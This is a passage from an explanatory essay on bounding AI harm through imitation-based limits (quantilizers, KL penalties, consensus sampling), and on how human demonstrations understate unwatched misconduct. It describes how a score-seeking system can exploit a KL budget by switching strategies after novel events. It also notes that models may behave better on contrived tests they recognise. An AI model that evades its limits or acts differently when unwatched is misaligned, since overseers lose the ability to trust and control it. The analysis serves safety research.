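With *q* = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it is among the demonstrators, and actions they never take stay impossible.

The score that ranks the actions may leave out some of the harm. For example, a score for closing complaints quickly takes no account of customers' privacy. Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden loss, meaning how much worse the action turns out than its score. If the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most *k*, then

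$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{k}{q}$$

The first step is valid only if *c* is never negative, so hidden errors must only ever make outcomes worse than their scores. Suppose instead that demonstrators choose equally often between an action with a hidden loss of 10 and one with a hidden benefit of 10. Their average hidden loss is zero, so the formula would promise that a quantilizer loses nothing. But if the harmful action has the higher score, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 picks it every time and loses 10. Carey gives a weaker limit for such cases. If no hidden benefit is larger than *b*, the average hidden loss is at most

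$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,b$$

which is 10 in this example. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

This condition is easy to meet when the question is how often a harmful act happens. The loss is then 1 if the act occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so it can't be negative, and the formula bounds the probability of harm.

The limit also holds only for a single choice. MIRI mentions Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes three choices in a row with *q* = 0.1, a harmful plan that needs an unusual choice each time could become 1,000 times as likely. A designer can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but that requires a base distribution over them.

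Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games with flawed scores, using recordings of people playing. They did better than systems that maximised the flawed score in all three games. They did clearly better than plain imitation in one game and somewhat worse in the other two. Carey notes that a quantilizer in practice learns from a sample of demonstrations and only approximates the distribution in the theorem, so it may do worse than the guarantee even if the demonstrators were typical.

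### From 2% to 80%

Suppose a harmful act appears in 0.2% of watched demonstrations, but the same people would commit it 8% of the time if nobody were watching. These invented numbers give an understatement ratio of 40. A designer who sets *q* at 0.1 and relies on the records will calculate that the system commits the act at most 2% of the time. If the system's base distribution instead reflects how people act unwatched, the upper limit is 80%.

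The quantilizer reaches the ceiling only if every harmful act scores in the top tenth. If harmful acts score no better or worse than others, it commits them as often as the people in its base distribution do. If they all score badly, it never commits them. But misconduct often scores well, because people usually break rules to get something. A trader who hides losses appears more profitable, and an engineer who skips safety checks finishes sooner.

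The designer can't repair the guarantee by choosing a more cautious *q*. Even at *q* = 1, where the system just imitates, the rate is 8%, or four times what the designer thought was the worst case.

Any method that limits harm to a multiple of some baseline has the same weakness. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine several models without knowing which are safe. Their method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and is likely to reject it if some of the others would hardly ever have produced it. After *R* rejections, it gives no answer. They prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest models, where the user decides how many models to count as safe. With *R* = 10, the ceiling is again 2% if that average risk is 0.2%, and 80% if it is 8%. Agreement among the models wouldn't help if they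 had all learned the same habit from the same kind of records.

### Limiting the average departure

Developers of language models more often use a different limit, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If a system takes action *a* with probability *π*(*a*) and the base distribution gives it *β*(*a*), the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

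The logarithm is zero for an action that is equally likely under both, and large for one that is much more likely under the system. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the actions the system takes, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is the average amount of evidence the actions would give an observer that they came from the system rather than the base distribution.

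To find the ceiling on harm, sort all the actions into harmful and harmless. If the base distribution gives harm a probability of *p*, a limit of 1 nat allows the system any probability *x* for which

$$x\ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p} \le 1$$

For *p* = 0.2%, the largest such *x* is about 25%. For *p* = 8%, it is about 64%.

| Limit on the system | Ceiling if base rate is 0.2% | Ceiling if base rate is 8% |
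|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | 0.2% | 8% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.5 | 0.4% | 16% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 2% | 80% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 20% | 100% (no protection) |
| KL divergence of at most 1 nat | 25% | 64% |

The KL ceiling rises only two and a half times, compared with 40 times for the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, but it starts so high that the smaller rise is no advantage. One nat of divergence is enough to make a rare harmful act 125 times as likely, as long as the system stays close to the base distribution the rest of the time. The quantilizer is further from its base distribution by this measure, at about 2.3 nats, but it can't make any act more than ten times as likely.

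*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) explains the difference in the context of copyright. The paper aims to keep a model close to one that has never seen a particular copyrighted work, so that it is unlikely to copy that work. A limit on how much more likely any single output can become also applies to every event, including copying. KL divergence limits only the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so the guarantee needs a further condition, that the logarithm is nearly always close to its average. The worst case above violates this condition because the average is 1, but the logarithm is about 4.8 for the quarter of actions that are harmful and about −0.3 for the rest.

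*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) has a simpler formula, which limits a model's harm to the reference model's harm plus the square root of twice the KL divergence. This formula adds to an understated reference rate instead of multiplying it. But the square root is large even for small divergences. At 0.01 nats it adds 14 percentage points, so the ceilings are about 14% and 22%. At 1 nat it adds 141 points, which puts the ceiling above 100% and makes the formula useless.

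It also matters whether the limit covers one action or a whole task. A divergence of about 6.2 nats is enough to raise the probability of an act from a base rate of 0.2% to certainty, and 2.5 nats is enough if the base rate is 8%. Developers commonly apply a fixed penalty to each token (a word or part of a word), and the divergence adds up over a long task.

### Close to the imitator but far from the person

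All these calculations assume that the base distribution correctly describes how the demonstrators behave, whether or not they are watched. In practice, that distribution comes from a model that predicts their behavior. Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system can stay close to such a model and still behave very differently from the demonstrators.

Suppose a trusted employee would never pay a supplier without an invoice. A predictor trained on a limited number of the employee's payments gives the act a probability of 0.5%, because so few payments can't show that it never happens. The divergence of the employee from the predictor is only about 0.005 nats. A system that behaves exactly like the predictor has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the employee, because it sometimes pays without an invoice and the employee never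 does.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a more worrying result about an idealised predictor that considers every possible pattern and favours simple ones. Such a predictor can't predict with certainty how people would act after something that has never happened before, so it has to assign some probability to all sorts of simple behaviour. A system that seeks a high score can wait for a new event and then switch to almost any simple high-scoring strategy with only a modest increase in KL divergence. More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and they do so extremely slowly. If every record came from a supervised shift, the first unsupervised shift would be such an event.

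Their experiment used a language model, Mixtral, to play both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to get positive replies from the student, as judged by another program, within a total KL budget for the conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored this as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all its budget to move towards silence and partly succeeded. Ten nats are enough to make a behaviour about 22,000 times as likely, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. So the trained teacher was probably further from human conversation than from the original model's imitation of it. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat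 version in 89%.

A silent teacher is harmless. The researchers say the systems they tested were too weak to show the full failure their theory predicts, but the experiment does show a system using a small budget to permanently change behaviour.

They suggest a more cautious imitator, which considers all the models of the demonstrator that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible models is correct, a system within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator.

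A cautious imitator might also reduce the understatement problem. Records of watched people fit two models equally well, one in which people snoop once they are alone and one in which they don't. The cautious imitator would use the lower probability of snooping. It would lose this protection if other data showed that people do snoop when alone, since the model of honest people would no longer be plausible. However, nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator.

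### A thousand clean records

A developer might find no harmful acts at all in 1,000 demonstrations. If each one had an independent probability *p* of containing a harmful act, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians use a shortcut, the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean records.

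The 0.3% limit applies only to watched people. With an understatement ratio of 40, the unwatched rate could be as high as 12%, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would have no meaningful ceiling on its misconduct rate. To lower the unwatched limit to 0.3%, the developer would need 40,000 clean records instead of 1,000. The developer would also have to know that the ratio was 40, which can't be estimated from watched records alone, however many there are.

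The calculation also treats the demonstrations as independent. If 20 people each produced 50 of them, and some people are honest while others are not, the developer has effectively seen only 20 cases. By the same formula, up to 14% of the people who might do this work could be dishonest.

Reviewers may also miss some of the harm, as the IRS's auditors do. According to GAO, correcting for what the auditors missed raised the estimate of tax lost to under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The IRS had not investigated why the correction was so large. If reviewers of demonstrations notice only half of the harmful acts, 1,000 apparently clean records put an upper limit of about 0.6% on the rate of harmful acts under monitoring.

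### Ratios from human studies

The invented ratio of 40 is within the range that researchers have found in people, but that range is enormous.

| Misconduct and comparison | Less chance of being caught | More chance of being caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force by police in Washington, without and with body cameras | no measurable difference | no measurable difference | about 1 |
| Detected theft by waiters, before and after managers got reports (before = 100) | 100 | 78 | 1.3 |
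| Missing spending on Indonesian roads, at 4% and 100% audit risk | 27.7% | 19.2% | 1.4 |
| Brazilian purchases with evidence of corruption, at about 5% and 25% audit risk | 32% | 17% | 1.9 |
| Missed hand-cleaning in São Paulo, without and with an observer | 60% | 29% | 2 |
| Danish self-employment income left out, self-reported and third-party reported | 11.6% | 0.9% | 13 |
| Hospital staff who snooped again, unwarned and warned | 40% | 2% | 22 |
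| American income misreported, with little or no reporting and on wages | 55% | 1% | 55 |
| Danish net income under-reported, self-reported and third-party reported | 36.9% | 0.3% | 123 |

The largest ratios come from tax, and they compare different kinds of income, which often belong to different people. The ratio of 123 is also sensitive to small changes in the evasion rate on income reported by third parties, which Kleven and colleagues put at only 0.3%. At 0.2% the ratio would be 185, and at 0.4% it would be 92. The American wages in the comparison were subject to withholding as well as reporting, as CRFB notes, so the ratio of 55 isn't due to visibility alone.

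Everyone in the hospital trial had already broken the rule once. The trial's ratio is 22 if we count the people who broke it again, and about 80 if we count their further violations. An AI designer would usually care about the number of harmful acts, but most of the other studies don't report it.

The small ratios don't transfer either. In most of these studies, the people with less chance of being caught still had some oversight, so the ratio for people with none could be higher. Studies of common lapses also can't show that the ratio is small for rare ones, because the more common a lapse is, the lower the maximum ratio. If watched staff in São Paulo miss 29% of the occasions for cleaning their hands, the ratio can't exceed 3.4, since unwatched staff can't miss more than 100%. For a harmful act that appears in 0.2% of demonstrations, the ratio could be as high as 500.

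In every study in the table that assigned monitoring at random, except the hospital trial, the ratio was about 2 or less. The hospital's email probably changed people's beliefs about being watched the most. The difference in belief between a paid demonstrator who expects a reviewer to check their work and a person who is sure that nobody will ever look is at least as large. A ratio well above 2 is therefore plausible for deliberate acts that people stand to gain from, but we can't tell from this evidence whether it would be 5 or 50.

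### Measuring people who think nobody is looking

To measure what unwatched people do, researchers have to find out without making them feel watched, and the people need a real opportunity to do harm.

An employer could randomly assign employees to be told that a reviewer will check 20%, 10% or 5% of their work, and then measure misconduct in every group in the same hidden way, as Olken's engineers did on the Indonesian roads. The difficulty is estimating how much misconduct would occur with no review. Suppose misconduct occurs in 1% of tasks when reviewers check 20% of them, 2% when they check 10%, and 4% when they check 5%. A straight line through the last two points gives 6% with no review. But if misconduct keeps doubling each time the chance of review halves, it reaches 16% when reviewers check 1.25% of tasks and is still rising. The data fit the doubling pattern better, but misconduct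 can't keep doubling indefinitely, and the employer could find out where the doubling stops only by including a group with no review.

Measuring rare acts also requires a lot of data. To distinguish reliably between rates of 0.2% and 0.4%, an employer would need about 12,000 independent tasks in each group. Somebody is also harmed by the extra misconduct, as patients were in the hospital trial. An ethics committee might accept such a trial for a few months to learn how to protect patients better, but it should not accept one where the harm is serious or irreversible. The employer would also have to mislead the staff about how much it can see, or at least leave them with a false impression.

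Recording people for so long that they stop noticing would avoid the need for random assignment. The clinicians in Tanzania soon returned to their usual care with an observer in the room, so an analyst could use only the recordings made after the rate of lapses levels off. However, a level rate shows only that people have stopped adjusting. They may still misbehave less than they would unwatched, especially when the misconduct is deliberate. The method is also intrusive, because months of recordings will include private conversations, as well as customers and colleagues who never agreed to take part. And the recordings are useful only to the extent that participants forget what they consented to.

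Researchers can also ask people what they have done, in a way that protects each person's answer. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed this technique, known as randomised response, in 1965. In one later version, each employee privately rolls a die before answering whether they have opened a customer's account without a reason. Those who roll a one must say yes, those who roll a six must say no, and everyone else tells the truth. A yes therefore proves nothing about the person who gave it. If a share *π* of the employees have snooped, the share who say yes is

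$$\text{yes} = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{4}{6}\,\pi \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\text{yes} - \tfrac{1}{6}\right)$$

If 22% of employees say yes, about 8% have snooped.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 employees, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Randomised response could therefore detect a rate of 8% but not one of 0.2%. It also relies on people following the instructions, and the die-roll experiments suggest that some won't. An honest employee who rolls a one may refuse to give an answer that looks like a confession. More fundamentally, the survey measures what people have done in a job that already has some checks, and they may not know what they would do without those checks. The ethical risk is small if the employer never tries to work out who said what,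 and employees have to believe that it won't.

An unannounced integrity test creates an opportunity for misconduct and records what people do with it. For example, an employer might put an invented celebrity's account in the customer database and count how many employees open it. This violates nobody's privacy, and employees who don't suspect a test behave as they would towards a real customer. List's study, which sent buyers to card dealers at their own stalls, had the same strength. But news of such tests spreads, and once employees know that any tempting file might be bait, the tests become a form of monitoring. That may reduce misconduct, but the tests no longer measure how employees behave when they think they are unobserved. An obvious trap also makes people look more honest than they are, and the same may happen with AI models that recognise a contrived scenario.

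Integrity tests deceive people and may tempt some who would never have looked for an opportunity. Using only the totals and punishing nobody would be fairer, although an employer who discovers a serious offence may have a duty to act. Employers can also leave a fake account open as bait, but they can't give employees a convincing chance to seize control of a bank or a government. To estimate the worst harms, researchers would therefore have to extrapolate from small temptations to very large ones, and the evidence on how stakes affect honesty is too weak to support that.

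### Keeping the conditions the same

A developer can also try to make the gap matter less by keeping the AI system under the conditions its demonstrators faced. If the demonstrators could open only the accounts assigned to them and a supervisor checked one task in ten, the system would get the same permissions and at least the same chance of review. The developer could then use the rate of misconduct in the watched records, without needing to know what the demonstrators would have done unwatched.

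The checks would have to be real, because a system that is only told someone is watching might learn from other evidence that nobody is, much as the public eventually learned that the risk of being caught in a drunk-driving crackdown was low. The reviewers would also need to be as good at recognising harm in the system's work as they were in the demonstrators' work, which is doubtful if the system does things no demonstrator would have thought of. Close review also exposes more customers' files to the reviewers, and a developer who wants very strictly supervised demonstrations has to impose that supervision on the workers who produce them.

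The greatest drawback is that the developer gives up much of the system's usefulness, since companies want AI systems partly because they can work faster and with less supervision than people. Matching the conditions also keeps the rate of harm the same but not the total. At 0.2% per task, a system that completes a million tasks a night would still commit 2,000 harmful acts, and a supervisor who used to check one task in ten would have to check 100,000 a night.
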